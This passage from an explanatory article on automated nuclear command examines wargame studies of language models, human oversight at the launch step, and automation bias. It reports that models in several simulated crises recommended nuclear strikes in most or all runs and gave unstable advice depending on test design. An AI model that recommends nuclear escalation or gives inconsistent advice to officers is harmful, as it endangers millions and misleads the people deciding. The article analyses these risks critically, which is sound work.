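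| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with defeat possible on a known turn | 100 percent of games |
| Touchent | Make one move to win against a defenceless enemy | 93 to 100 percent of runs |

These figures depend on the design of the test at least as much as on the model. In Touchent's game, the instructions told the model that its leaders expected it to win and did not mention casualties. Payne's rules punished a side that held back while the other advanced. Jensen and colleagues offered "no escalation" as an ordinary answer, with no bad consequences for choosing it.

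The tests can't be used to estimate how often a system installed by an army would choose nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues point out that such a system would have its own instructions, documents and software tools, and might behave differently from the bare model. An article in War on the Rocks complained that commentators had drawn sweeping and opposite conclusions from Payne's study, including that AI will necessarily create new routes to escalation if armies build it into their decision systems. His results support the narrower claim that models which seem restrained in one setting can recommend nuclear strikes in another.

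The instability of the models' answers is the finding most likely to apply outside the experiments. An officer who asks a model for advice once may not realise that it would have answered differently on the next try. But this concerns software that advises people. If Perimeter has an automatic mode, it probably follows fixed rules about explosions and lost contact, and experiments with language models can't show whether its sensors would misfire.

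### Is the person at the last step a real check?

Podvig sees little difference between a wire and an officer who obeys a red light. He worries more about the people who assess early-warning data and, in Russia, decide whether to issue the preliminary command. If they also act automatically, he argues, having them in the loop may not matter.

Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it mostly data that confirmed their fears, so its results confirmed them too. This contributed to a war scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) argues that efforts to regulate military AI still neglect the risk of escalation from software that advises decision makers.

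Psychologists call the tendency to trust a computer too much automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues asked volunteers to monitor a simulated cockpit, some with the help of a computer that was usually but not always right. The volunteers with the computer did worse. They missed problems it failed to point out, and followed its bad advice even when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

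In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a computer or a person. People who knew least about artificial intelligence (AI) were slightly suspicious of it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Training might therefore help, but a short course could leave officers at the stage where they trust AI most.

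Soldiers have made the same mistake with real weapons. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer classified the jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system.

Podvig himself raises the obvious objection to his argument, that people have hesitated, and cites Petrov and the missile divisions that ignored a mistaken order. An automatic system would have obeyed every time. In Schneider and colleagues' game, too, a head of government who pushed for nuclear strikes complained of being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team.

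But these people had more than the signal to go on, such as satellite images, the knowledge that the country was at peace, or teammates who could argue. A crew under a mountain might have none of this. Its instruments would show explosions and a failed communication line, and that line might be its only means of checking them. Skitka's volunteers often followed the computer even with good instruments in front of them. An isolated crew has less evidence to contradict the computer, so it could stop a false launch mainly by refusing to follow its orders.

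Podvig is therefore largely right about the bunker, unless its crew has an independent way to check, such as a radio that picks up foreign stations, like a British submarine commander's. The same reasoning supports his point about early warning. Officers there can compare satellite and radar data and telephone other posts, so more is lost if they stop using their judgement. The last officer has some value even without information, because any chance of refusal lowers the risk of a false launch. But a crew that refused half the time would also fail to retaliate after half of all real attacks.

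It is hard to estimate from any of these experiments how often a real crew would refuse. The MPs were the targets of a threat, and Schneider's teams had hours to debate and a long list of options. The volunteers in the automation experiments had to accept or reject a computer's judgement, as a crew would, but they risked nothing worse than a wrong answer. The thought of killing millions might make an officer hesitate where a student wouldn't. Brezhnev's hand shook in 1972 even though he knew he was taking part in an exercise.

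Missile forces look for people who will turn the launch key. In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that an order to launch had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.
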